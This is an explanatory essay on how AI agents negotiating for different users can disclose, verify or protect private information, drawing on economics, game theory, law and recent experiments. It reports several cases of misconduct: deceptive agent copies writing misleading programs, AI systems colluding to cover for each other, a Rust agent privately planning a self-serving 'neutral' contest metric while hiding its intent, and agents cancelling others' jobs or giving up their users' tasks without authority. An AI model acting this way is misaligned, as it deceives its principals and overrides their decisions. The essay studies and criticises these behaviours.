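| None | $12,000 | $15,000 |
| $15,000 | $11,000 | $13,000 |
| $15,000 and $13,000 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| $15,000, $13,000 and $11,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |

If nobody shows a report, every car sells for $12,000, so the owner of the best car gains $3,000 by showing one. Buyers then know that the remaining cars are worth only $11,000 on average, which gives the owner of the $13,000 car a reason to show a report too. The owner of the $11,000 car then has the same reason. Only the owner of the worst car shows no report, and buyers treat a missing report as proof that a car is worth $9,000.

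Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981, and economists call the process *unravelling*. The argument suggests that an agent can get a truthful answer simply by asking for proof and assuming the worst if none arrives. For example, if every employee's agent can show a work order from its user, an agent that won't show one looks like an intruder.

Unravelling stops early if proof is expensive. If a report costs $1,500, it is still worth buying for the owners of the two best cars, who gain $3,000 and $2,000. The owner of the $11,000 car would gain only $1,000 and so stays silent, and buyers pay $10,000 for either of the two worst cars.

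It also stops if buyers can't tell whether a seller has anything to show. Suppose half of all sellers, chosen at random, have no report. A missing report is then weaker evidence of a bad car, and buyers will pay about $11,330 for a car without one. An owner whose report puts the car at $11,000 does better by hiding the report. This problem is common with instructions. If an agent never mentions a deadline, its rival can't tell whether the agent is hiding one or its principal never set one.

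Disclosure may also be incomplete because the recipient has too few ways to respond. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, give the example of a product whose quality could be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer will take the product with an add-on only if she expects its quality to be at least 0.75. If the seller makes money only on the add-on, he can just prove that the quality is above 0.5, because qualities between 0.5 and 1 average 0.75. Even a seller with a perfect product has no reason to prove more, since the buyer can't buy more than the product and the add-on. Similarly, an agent that only wants a rival to pause its work needn't prove exactly how urgent its own job is, just that it is urgent enough.

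Finally, the recipient may use the proof against the agent. Ali and colleagues study cases in which a speaker gains nothing from full disclosure but can do better with a vague proof than with silence. Suppose a program costs nothing to copy and a buyer might be willing to pay anything from $0 to $100. A seller who knows nothing else does best by charging $50, so a buyer who would pay only $40 goes without. If the buyer proves that its limit is $40, the seller charges $40. But if the buyer proves only that it can't pay more than $50, perhaps by showing a company spending rule, the seller's best price is $25, and the buyer gains $15.

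In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) tested messages that listeners could verify and messages they couldn't, and found that participants broadly reacted as theory predicts, though some behaved differently. An agent that assumes the worst whenever a rival stays silent will therefore sometimes misjudge one that had nothing to hide.

### Disclosing only if the other side does

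Proving a useful fact sometimes means revealing another that a rival could exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war. The first could prevent the war by letting the other's inspectors confirm its army's strength, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which their country could attack. The first country therefore keeps them out, and if its rival thinks it is probably weak, they go to war. An agent would have the same problem if it had to show a rival its monitoring program to prove that it could defend its work.

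The country would be safer if it could disclose everything on condition that the other side disclosed too and didn't attack. But with a promise like "I'll tell you if you tell me," each side waits for the other, and whoever speaks last can break the promise. DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution builds on *program equilibrium*, an idea the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004.

Two selfish players who meet once in a prisoner's dilemma would ordinarily both defect. Tennenholtz imagined a version in which the players submit programs to act for them, and each program can read the other before acting. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to me, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." Both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one, because the other player's program would then defect.

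This program is fragile, because it will defect against a copy that contains one extra space. Later researchers therefore designed programs that check what their opponent will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses one called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each is trying to prove something about the other.

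Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 program uses simulation instead. It cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise does whatever its opponent would do when playing against it. When two copies play, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on until a simulated copy cooperates outright. Every copy above it in the chain then cooperates too.

DiGiovanni and Clifton added private information. In their model, each player submits a device that reads the other players' devices and decides both how to act and whether to disclose. The model makes some strong assumptions:

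- The devices really do control what the players do.
- A player can disclose its true information or nothing, but can't present false information as true.
- The players share a trustworthy source of random numbers.

If every player submits the agreed device, they all disclose their information and carry out the agreed plan. If one submits something different, the others withhold their information from that player and act to limit its gains. The main theorem is that this can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect if the others limited its gains in this way. The two countries, for example, could divide the territory peacefully, with nobody attacking the weak point.

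In an earlier model by Françoise Forges, which had no verifiable disclosure, an outcome could last only if no player would gain by pretending to be in a different position. That rules out some good outcomes, such as the even split of the savings in the server-time example, because a weak rival would gain by pretending to be strong. With DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices, a weak rival has to show its true strength to get any deal, and it accepts its share of 30 because fighting would give it only 20.

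The paper also gives a version that uses simulation, so the players don't need identical programs. This version has a small weakness, because a program will sometimes cooperate outright, even with a cheat. If the chance of cooperating outright is 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

Conditional promises can still be consistent with more than one outcome, or with none. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives the example of two people planning a holiday. If each says "I'll go if you go, and stay if you stay", they can keep their promises by both going or both staying. If one instead says "I'll go only if you stay", no outcome satisfies both promises. So when two agents each promise to disclose if the other does, they also need a rule, such as "if we've both promised, we both disclose".

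Today's agents can't easily meet the model's assumptions. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that an agent would have to convince its rival that the code it showed was the code controlling it. Its code might also contain its secrets, as a system prompt often does, so the rival would learn them by reading the conditions for disclosure. They suggest keeping the strategy separate from the private facts, or sending copies of both agents into a sealed computing environment, where the copies could read each other but report only what both sides had agreed to release. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete its contents.

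### When language models read each other's programs

Language models make part of this theory testable, because they can read a program or a strategy without proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they also scrambled every other name in the code. Models made more mistakes on programs that used randomness. Newer models would probably do better.

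The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other over ten rounds. Before writing each new program, a copy could read the one its opponent had just used. Some copies were told to earn as much as possible, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. The deceptive copies wrote programs meant to mislead but did not do much better than their opponents. The honest copies lost only a moderate amount to them.

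When the researchers used these results to simulate competition over many generations, the outcome depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of either honest or deceptive agents could last. In a grid-based coin-collecting game, agents that just pursued their own score took over. Being able to read each other's code therefore didn't ensure cooperation. The copies also read programs that their opponents could replace before the next round. Similarly, a rival could show an agent its current instructions and then receive new ones.

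In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a model repeatedly improve its program in response to another player's code. This worked in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, but the players in those settings had much more of a shared interest than rivals do.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) is probably the closest test to agents reading each other's prompts. Glass ran a tournament between nine strategies, each written in ordinary English, for a game in which one player either keeps a sum of money or splits it equally with another. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the first player's strategy required. The most successful strategy, which shared only with players that would share with it, scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always keeping the money.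 When two copies of the top strategy met, sharing and keeping were both consistent with "share if they would share with me", and Claude chose sharing. Two other models agreed with at least 96% of Claude's decisions.

Glass's game left out the main difficulty, which is that a real rival could publish a generous strategy and follow a selfish one. In the game, Claude applied every strategy as written.

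Greater openness also has a drawback for everyone else. In simulations with simple programs, Duclaux and colleagues found that the more each program could learn about its opponent, the more the programs cooperated. The researchers use this cooperation as a model of collusion, such as two AI systems covering for each other when they are supposed to report each other's mistakes.

### Ways to check a rival's instructions

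An agent can limit its losses by exchanging facts one at a time. Suppose each side has four facts to share, and giving one away for nothing would cost its principal $100. An agent that sends all four at once risks $400, but one that waits for a reply after each fact risks only $100 at a time. A rival that has received the last fact it wants has no reason to send its own, so the last fact should be a minor one.

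The agents can also exchange facts almost simultaneously. Each first sends a *hash*, a short code calculated from its message that doesn't reveal the message. Once both hashes have arrived, the agents send their messages, and each checks that the other's message produces the hash it received. This stops a rival from adjusting its story to fit the other agent's message, though not from preparing a false one in advance. If a message is easy to guess, such as a price, the agent should add a long random string to it before calculating the hash. Otherwise the rival could calculate the hash of every likely price until it found a match.

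A *digital signature* can show that whoever holds a particular key approved a text and that nobody has changed it since. If a user signs a work order, a rival can check that it was signed with that user's key.

*Hardware attestation* can go further by having a protected part of a computer's processor record which software the computer has loaded and sign that record with a key the chip's maker vouches for. With a suitable set-up, an agent could prove that a particular model was running with a particular system prompt.

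But an attested prompt may not contain all of the agent's instructions. The principal could have written a bland prompt for rivals to see and sent the real orders in a later message or a file. Attestation also doesn't show that the model will obey the prompt or that the prompt is true. If the prompt includes "the user needs this by Friday", attestation proves only that those words are there. An attacker with physical access to the machine might also be able to steal the key. The rival has to read whatever the agent attests, which is another reason to keep the goal and the agent's authority in a separate document.

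A *confidentiality agreement* can forbid the rival's principal from passing on what the rival learns, using it next year or training a model on it. But a rival that has agreed not to use a price limit still knows the limit when it chooses its next offer, and it is hard to prove that the limit influenced the offer. The agent also needs authority to sign the agreement, or its principal may not be protected by it.

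In a US legal dispute, *Federal Rule of Evidence 408* gives some protection without an agreement. Neither side can generally use settlement offers, or statements made in settlement talks, to prove or disprove a disputed claim or its amount, or to show that a witness has contradicted an earlier statement. So if a company's agent says during settlement talks that the company delivered late, the customer generally can't use that statement to prove the claim.

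The rule has several gaps. A court may allow the statement for another purpose, such as showing that a witness is biased. The customer can still prove the late delivery with the original shipping records. The rule covers only disputed claims, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary car sale. Even in a dispute, it doesn't stop the other side from using what it learned to bargain harder.

### A staged exchange in the shared program

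The three agents in the shared program could combine some of these methods. They have no private channel, and all have administrator rights on the shared machine, so any of them could alter a note or forge one in another's name. But each has its own virtual machine, where it can create a signing key that the others can't reach. If it posts the public key with its first note, the others can tell whether later notes come from the same agent.

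The Rust agent could start by posting a note and pausing, and then wait for a reply before each new step.

| Step | What each agent posts | What the agents then know | What each agent risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I'm doing authorised work. I won't touch your files for ten minutes. Please do the same." | Who is willing to reply, and whether the deletions stop | Ten minutes of lost ground |
| 2 | A hash of its goal, then the goal: "My user asked me to move this program to Rust." | That the three tasks conflict, and whether each stated goal matches the code | A rival knows which language to block, though the code had mostly shown this |
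| 3 | Its user's name and a signed work order | Which colleagues need to talk to each other | An impostor learns a name that it could misuse |
| 4 | Any reasons and deadlines that its user has agreed to share | Whether one version might satisfy more than one user | A rival learns what its user cares about and how long it can wait |

The agents can check most of the first three steps. The logs show whether the deletions have stopped, the files show which language each agent is using, and the company directory shows whether the users exist. Claims made in the fourth step are mostly hard to verify, and every agent has an incentive to make its own user's deadline seem the most urgent, which is a good reason to leave that step until the users can speak for themselves.

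If the TypeScript agent replies but the Go agent doesn't, the Rust and TypeScript agents can continue while protecting their work from the Go agent. The Go agent may not have found the note, so its silence doesn't prove hostility. If the TypeScript agent accepts the pause and then deletes more Rust files, the Rust agent has lost a few minutes and revealed almost nothing. The Rust agent should then stop the exchange and contact its user. No step requires a password, so if an agent asks for one, the others have a reason to stop.

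Each agent should also read the replies before doing anything else. In one test, Paliskara and colleagues stopped agents from placing a group food order until they had read their messages. This fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did.

Agents that have told each other their true goals may still try to gain an advantage afterward. When some Mythos 5 agents proposed a contest between the three versions, the Rust agent looked for performance measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept, according to Anthropic's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions*. Even with good reason to believe everything the Rust agent said about its task, the others could still have wanted to choose the measures themselves.

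## Telling a neutral intermediary instead of the rival

In a staged exchange, each agent still learns some of the other's secrets. The agents could instead confide in a neutral intermediary, which proposes terms without passing on what either side told it. The intermediary is still a third party, so each agent needs its principal's permission to confide in it.

The agents for the machine's customer and supplier could each privately tell the intermediary which term matters most to their principal. The intermediary would then propose that the customer choose the delivery date and the supplier choose the warranty. Neither agent would get the chance to hear the other's priority first and exploit it.

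An intermediary's proposal can still reveal a secret. If the intermediary in the car sale always suggests the midpoint between the two reservation values, it will suggest $13,500. The buyer's agent knows its own ceiling is $15,000, so it can work out that the seller's minimum is $12,000, reject the proposal and offer $12,000. The intermediary could instead suggest what similar cars sell for, as long as that price lies between the two reservation values. Each agent would then learn only that the other side could accept that price.

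### Private meetings and legal protection

Human mediators often meet each side alone, ask what they may repeat, and carry proposals back and forth. Diplomats call this *shuttle diplomacy*, and Henry Kissinger made it famous in the Middle East in the 1970s. Unlike an arbitrator, a mediator can't impose a settlement.

About a dozen US states have adopted the Uniform Mediation Act of 2001. In most legal proceedings, it lets the parties to a mediation refuse to reveal what anyone said during it and stop others from revealing it. This is broader than Rule 408's protection for settlement talks, though the Act makes exceptions, such as for threats of violence.

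AI agents may get little help from this law. The Act covers the mediation of disputes, so it wouldn't normally apply to a car sale. It also defines a mediator as an individual, so what an agent tells a language model may not be protected. Agents that use a language model as an intermediary would need a confidentiality agreement with the company that runs it.

### Improving a deal after signing it

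An agent takes less risk by confiding in an intermediary after the two sides have made a deal. Raiffa (1985), in *Post-settlement settlements*, proposed a procedure for this, which Yang and Nyarko describe in roughly these steps:

1. The two sides negotiate as usual and reach an agreement.
2. A neutral expert talks to each side separately and invites it to share private information.
3. The expert drafts a replacement that should suit both sides better.
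4. Each side accepts or rejects the draft. It takes effect only if both accept, and otherwise the first agreement stands.

Weiss's *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* describes a simpler version in which the two sides ask each other how they could improve the agreement. This needs no expert, but each side has to tell the other what it wants.

Suppose the car's buyer starts a new job on Monday and has kept this secret. Once the agents have signed a contract for $13,500 with a handover in two weeks, the seller can no longer use the job to raise the price, because the buyer can insist on the signed terms. The buyer's agent can then tell the intermediary about the job. If the seller privately tells the intermediary that he is paying for a parking space and would like the car gone, the intermediary can propose a handover on Saturday.

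The deadline would still give the seller some leverage if he knew about it. If getting the car on Saturday is worth $400 to the buyer, the seller could refuse the earlier date unless the buyer paid him $300. The buyer would still keep everything secured in the first contract, but only $100 of the new gain. With an intermediary, the seller sees only the proposed date, not the reason for it.

This protection works only if the first agreement is binding. The procedure could also make the first negotiation harder, because an agent that expects a second stage might demand terms it doesn't want in order to trade them away later. Yang and Nyarko also object that the second stage is just a new negotiation in which both sides have better fallbacks. They cite evidence that better fallbacks don't necessarily make people more open and may make them less so.

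### A language model as the intermediary

Yang and Nyarko tested Raiffa's procedure in January 2026 with 344 people in the United States. In each pair, one person played a geography teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. They negotiated by text chat and could make binding offers. Pairs in the control group kept whatever agreement they reached.

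In the other group, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person privately for three minutes. It could see the agreement and the chat but not the person's confidential instructions, though people could paste in any part they wanted to share. A second program read both interviews and drafted a replacement agreement. Both people accepted the replacement in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). In nine pairs only one person accepted it, and in one pair neither did.

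The 319 people who reached an agreement and completed the survey rated five statements from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings.

| Statement | Without the intermediary | With it |
|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| It feels fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
| I am satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
| The other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
| It is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 |

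All the differences except the last were statistically significant. The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs, and mostly added other terms. Only 16% of these pairs had included any such terms in their own agreements, and many of those just restated the price or who would own the domain. Every proposal included some, most commonly about when and how the buyer would pay (70 pairs) and who would handle the transfer and its fees (65 pairs).

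This suggests that people will confide in a language model and often like what it proposes, but it doesn't show that the new agreements were better. Nobody transferred a real domain, and the researchers didn't score the agreements by how much each person gained. Some terms may only describe what would have happened anyway. The researchers had told people that the AI would look for "win-win improvements", and the control group had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from that description or from the attention of being interviewed.

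The participants also had little reason to deceive the intermediary. Each could earn a bonus of up to $3 for a good agreement and was told they weren't competing with their partner for it. Agents for two companies would often be competing and might treat the interview as another chance to bargain. The experiment also didn't measure whether people could infer each other's secrets from the proposals.

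Earlier software did much worse. Yang and Nyarko describe a 1997 study by Rangaswamy and Shell in which 14 pairs reached agreements that could be improved and then used the software's post-settlement stage. Six reopened their deal and three improved it. In a 2016 study of the Inspire system by Gettinger and colleagues, 163 pairs reached such agreements. Of these, 52 entered the post-settlement stage and 21 improved their deal, or about one in eight of the 163.

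These programs calculated better deals from preferences people had stated before negotiating. People in the 1997 study said their preferences had since changed, but Inspire didn't let them update those preferences. They also had to resume negotiating with each other, which some found unpleasant. People can tell a language model what they want now, and it can write the new agreement for them. But the older studies counted measured improvements and the new one counted acceptances, so the gap between 87% and one in eight overstates the progress.

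### A mediator between AI agents

Erdogan and colleagues tested a mediator with AI agents in 30 of their trading markets. The two traders and the mediator were copies of the same model, and the researchers repeated the test with four models. They told the mediator to maximize the total gain. It proposed a swap, which happened only if both traders privately accepted it.

Exact values helped when only a mediator used them, on both traders' behalf, and the total gain came close to the maximum. But when the traders negotiated directly in the same markets, all four models did worse with exact values than with a ranking of preferences.

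The mediator did worse than direct negotiation when it had only rankings or no information about the traders' values. The traders could learn from each other's messages and offers, while the mediator had only the information it was given. An agent that tells an intermediary almost nothing may therefore do better negotiating directly with its rival.

The experiment changed the goal and the rules as well as who had the information, so it can't show how much each mattered. The mediator also aimed for the largest total, which might leave one trader with very little. Most importantly, the researchers gave the mediator the true values, whereas a real intermediary would have to ask the agents, who might lie.

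### Why agents might lie to a mediator

An agent that would lie to its rival may have the same reason to lie to a mediator. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, show this with an example much like the earlier one about server time. Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a fight. Fighting would cost the first side 10 and the second side either 10 or 50, with equal probability. Only the second side knows which.

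The second side will accept no less than 40 if its cost is 10, and will accept anything if its cost is 50. As in the earlier example, the first side does best to gamble. Demanding everything is worth 70 to it on average, compared with 60 for a safe offer of 40, but leads to a fight half the time.

Suppose the second side can tell a mediator what fighting would cost it. If the mediator passes this on, a side with a cost of 50 gets nothing by telling the truth and 40 by claiming its cost is only 10, so it lies. If the mediator keeps it secret, the first side learns nothing and still demands everything.

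Fey and Ramsay prove that this is true more generally. When each side's secret is its own cost of fighting and either side can refuse a settlement, a mediator that learns only what the parties tell it can't achieve anything they couldn't achieve by talking directly. It makes no difference whom the mediator favours or how many times it goes back and forth between them.

A mediator with its own source of information can do more. In 1990, Robert Gates, then a senior American official, used US intelligence and war games to persuade India and Pakistan that neither would benefit from a war. Fey and Ramsay also cite research by Savun that put the chance of successful mediation at 1.4% for mediators with no independent information and 39.7% for those with a lot. Savun used mediators' embassies, trade and alliances to estimate how much they knew. These ties also give a country influence, so information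 may not explain the whole difference.

In the shared program, an intermediary with access to the company's work orders could check each agent's task. It would still have to take the agents' word for how much each user would mind waiting, which is closer to the kind of secret in Fey and Ramsay's model.

### When hiding weakness can prevent a fight

A mediator can sometimes help without any information of its own. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) studied a conflict in which each side's strength is secret but its cost of fighting is not.

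Suppose two agents want server time worth 100, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. A fight destroys 30 of the 100. A strong agent wins the remaining 70 against a weak one, while two agents of equal strength expect 35 each.

If the agents openly reveal their strength, a strong agent will insist on 70 whenever its rival is weak. This gives weak agents a reason to claim to be strong. To deter false claims, two agents that both claim to be strong must fight 80% of the time. Both are strong in a quarter of cases, so they fight in 20% of cases overall.

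A mediator can reduce this to 12.5% if it hears from each agent privately and follows these rules:

- If both agents say they are weak, it recommends an even split.
- If only one says it is strong, it recommends 70 for that agent five times in eight, and otherwise an even split.
- If both say they are strong, it recommends an even split half the time, and otherwise walks away and lets them fight.

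A strong agent that the intermediary tells to "take half" can't tell whether its rival is weak. Given the odds that it is, the strong agent expects exactly 50 from fighting, so it has no reason to refuse. A weak agent expects 43.75 whether it tells the intermediary the truth or lies, so it gains nothing by lying.

The mediator has to be willing to walk away even when it could still make peace. Otherwise every weak agent would claim to be strong. A person might find this hard, but a published program could do it reliably.

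Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) tested a computer mediator in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*. People were more honest with the mediator than with each other, and more willing to admit weakness, but they made peace no more often. The method is fragile because if even a few weak players claim to be strong, an even split becomes a sign of a weak opponent, and strong players should start to refuse it. The players also had little reason to be careful, since two thirds of the weak ones lost no more than 5% through their mistakes. AI agents might follow the strategy more exactly, but an agent that occasionally lies could cause the same problem.

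### Good deals that no mediator can guarantee

Mediators face a similar limit in ordinary sales. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of rules can guarantee every worthwhile sale if it meets three conditions:

- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, with no outside subsidy.
- Each side knows only its own value, and neither can be sure beforehand that a sale is worthwhile.

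Even if both sides report to a coordinator in complete confidence, each has a reason to slant its report, because the report affects the price.

In their example, a seller and a buyer each value an object at an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the unit is $1,000 and the object is a bicycle. Both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. A seller who values the bicycle at $400 does best by asking for about $517, and a buyer who values it at $600 does best by offering about $483. So they don't trade, although a sale would have created $200 of surplus.

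When both sides bid this way, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, or $250. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other rules that meet the conditions produce a larger total gain in this example. A coordinator could get the same result with honest reports by announcing in advance that it will approve a sale only if the gap is at least 1/4, in effect shading the reports for both sides.

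If *g* is the gap between the two values, the average gain from making every worthwhile trade is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 1/6.

Here 1 − *g* is the probability density of a gap of size *g*. Leaving out gaps below 1/4 gives

∫<sub>1/4</sub><sup>1</sup> *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 9/64,

which is about 84% of 1/6. The best rules lose 44% of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the gain, because the trades they lose are the least valuable ones.

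| Rules | When a sale happens | Share of worthwhile sales | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Whenever the buyer's value is higher | 100% | 100% |
| Best possible under the conditions | Gap of at least 1/4 | 56% | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Both sides accept the price | 50% | 75% |
| Broker that maximises its own profit | Gap of at least 1/2 | 25% | 50% |

An outsider could make the ideal possible by paying the traders to take part, but the subsidy would have to average at least 1/6, which equals the whole expected gain from trade.

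In this example, the fixed price captures 75% of the possible gain even though neither side has to confide in anyone. Confiding in a perfectly designed intermediary would raise that share to only 84%. More generally, McAfee (2007) found in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gain if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value. Two agents that disagree only about price may therefore do well to look up a fair price and each accept or reject it.

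The theorem also doesn't cover every sale. If everyone knew that sellers like this one would take $12,000 and that buyers would pay at least $15,000, a price of $13,500 would always work. And people don't always know at the start what a deal is worth to them. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator that meets privately and repeatedly with each side, helping them gradually learn what the deal is worth to them while proposing terms. In the model, such a mediator can always reach an efficient settlement, while one that uses a single round can't.

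### Learning only whether a deal is possible

Two agents may be able to compare their limits without revealing them to anyone. *Secure computation* lets several parties calculate something from their private numbers while revealing only the result. In the car sale, the result could show only whether the buyer's ceiling is at least as high as the seller's minimum.

*Privacy and Data Balkanization* (2020) describes a simple version. The seller's agent lists prices at or above the seller's minimum, and the buyer's agent writes down a bid. Each agent has a secret key for scrambling numbers, and the result is the same whichever key they apply first. They scramble the list and the bid with both keys and look for a match. If they find one, the bid is high enough. If not, neither agent learns the other's number.

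The agents in *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) run a more advanced check before bargaining. The check takes about 0.12 seconds on a high-end device, and it raised the negotiation success rate by 8% because agents stopped pursuing impossible deals.

But the calculation can't verify that the numbers are true. The seller's agent could enter $14,000 instead of $12,000. If the answer is yes, the seller's agent learns that the buyer can pay at least $14,000, and the buyer's agent learns nothing true about the seller's minimum. If the seller's agent could repeat the check ten times with different figures, it could narrow down a ceiling between $10,000 and $18,000 to within about $8. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) describes a protocol in which a victim and an attacker can each detect whether the other tampers with the calculation, but not whether the other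 entered an honest figure.

The agents can discourage probing by running the check once and making the numbers binding. Gertner and Miller's *Settlement Escrows* proposes a similar procedure to speed up the settlement of lawsuits. Each side gives a neutral party a confidential offer, and if the offers overlap, the case settles at the midpoint. A single binding check makes a false figure riskier but doesn't remove the reason to use one. If the seller's agent enters $14,000 and the buyer's enters $15,000, the price will be $14,500 instead of $13,500. Both agents still have the same reason to misstate their limits as the buyer and seller in Myerson and Satterthwaite's bicycle sale.

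Goals and reasons are harder to compare by formula than prices. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025) proposes using a language model as the trusted third party for such tasks. The model would keep no memory of the conversation, and strict limits on its output would prevent it from revealing private facts. It could read that one user wants a faster program and another wants code the team can read, then report only that a faster TypeScript version might suit both.

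The agents could also negotiate inside secure hardware. In *NDAI Agreements* (2025), an inventor's agent can show an invention to a buyer's agent inside a sealed environment. If they agree on a price, the environment releases the invention and the payment. Otherwise, it deletes everything. However, *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that researchers have broken into such hardware by studying side effects such as the timing of its memory use.

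### Who chooses the intermediary, and what if it leaks?

If a car dealer chooses the intermediary, the buyer has reason to worry. The dealer may use it for a thousand sales a year and learn how its proposals reflect what each side told it in confidence, while the buyer uses it once. The intermediary may also have a financial incentive to keep the dealer's business. The Uniform Mediation Act requires mediators to disclose such conflicts of interest, and agents could ask the company behind an AI intermediary to do the same.

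An intermediary that both sides choose can still do harm. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, a broker that controls the only route to a sale and wants the largest profit blocks three quarters of the worthwhile trades and keeps half of the gain from the rest. A broker that earns a commission on each sale instead has an incentive to push through deals that a party should refuse. A flat fee that both sides share avoids both problems. Yang and Nyarko argue that an intermediary can be loyal to two people at once, especially in a single transaction where it doesn't profit from their information.

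A leak from an intermediary could be worse than one from an agent, because the intermediary holds both sides' secrets and a rival is more likely to believe a secret that the other side shared in confidence. Language models that leak secrets as negotiators could also leak them as mediators, and a rival could question a mediator directly or try to trick it with prompt injection. Yang and Nyarko's design makes it harder to extract secrets this way. The program that interviewed each person received only the agreement and the chat. A separate program read both interviews and drafted the proposal, but didn't talk to anyone.

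The earlier rule for disclosure also applies to an intermediary. Using the same figures as before, the expected benefit of confiding the seller's $12,000 minimum is $50 and the expected cost of a leak is $1,200, so the seller's agent should confide it only if the chance of a leak is below about 4%. Few AI intermediaries could show that they are this reliable. But the agent may not need to take the risk, because once the agents have signed a contract, the intermediary can propose an earlier handover without knowing either side's price limit.

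## Agreeing a truce within the agent's authority and reporting it

Agents that understand each other's instructions can still agree to a truce that their principals would have refused. In the shared-program experiment, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in nearly every episode. In several of those episodes, two of the three users lost what they had asked for.

### A contest between three languages

In these episodes, the agents agreed to test how well the program performed in each language and keep the winner. In private reasoning that Anthropic published, one Rust agent planned to propose an objective test that it expected Rust to win. It called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping" (choosing measurements to suit your own side). The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed the program to the Rust agent and gave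 up their users' tasks.

The contest had some merit as a way to end a fight. Every agent could check the results, and the losers kept their word, so nobody had to lock anybody out.

But if, as supposed earlier, the Rust user wanted a faster service and the TypeScript user wanted code that the team could read, a speed test would measure only what the Rust user cared about. A fairer contest would also have compared how easily the team could maintain each version, and someone with no stake in the result would have chosen the measures. The Rust agent also tried to make its choice look neutral, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rule against deliberately creating false impressions.

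*The Agents Called a Truce* concludes that the truce succeeded but the delegation failed. Even a fair contest between the agents would have failed to represent two of the users. If the agents had drawn lots, the TypeScript agent would still have given away a decision that belonged to its user.

An arrangement can even benefit the group while harming one of its members. Paliskara and colleagues had between 4 and 16 agents share an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their users' jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually completed more valuable work overall, but a researcher could still wake up to find that a colleague's agent had cancelled her job.

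### Who decides whether to settle

A lawyer may not give up a client's case just because the other side's proposal seems fair. The American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021) reproduces Model Rule 1.2(a), under which a lawyer must "abide by a client's decision whether to settle a matter". The client also decides the objectives, while the lawyer has more freedom over how to pursue them. By this standard, the TypeScript agent could choose how to organise the code but not whether the move to TypeScript goes ahead.

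The client can make the decision in advance. Under a comment to Model Rule 1.4, which appears in the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.4. Client Communications*, a lawyer must promptly tell the client what a settlement offer contains, unless the client has already said that such an offer would be acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorised the lawyer to answer it. If the TypeScript user had said, "I prefer TypeScript, but go with whatever runs fastest", the agent could have entered the contest and accepted the result.

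Lawyers may also make some choices during a negotiation without first asking the client. LawShelf, a provider of online law courses, gives the example of a lawyer on the phone with a negotiator who is about to leave on a trip. The lawyer doesn't have to put the negotiator on hold to discuss strategy with the client, but must promptly tell the client what happened on the call. An AI agent needs this latitude less, because it can usually message its user while it continues negotiating. But the user may take hours to reply, so the agent still has to know which steps it can take alone.

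A settlement may not hold if the agent lacked authority to make it. LawShelf cites *Makins v District of Columbia*, in which a lawyer agreed to settle an employee's case in her absence, and the court held that the lawyer had no power to do so. Under general agency law, a settlement can still bind a principal whose own conduct made the other side reasonably believe that the agent had authority. A rival that wants a lasting agreement therefore has its own reason to ask for proof of authority.

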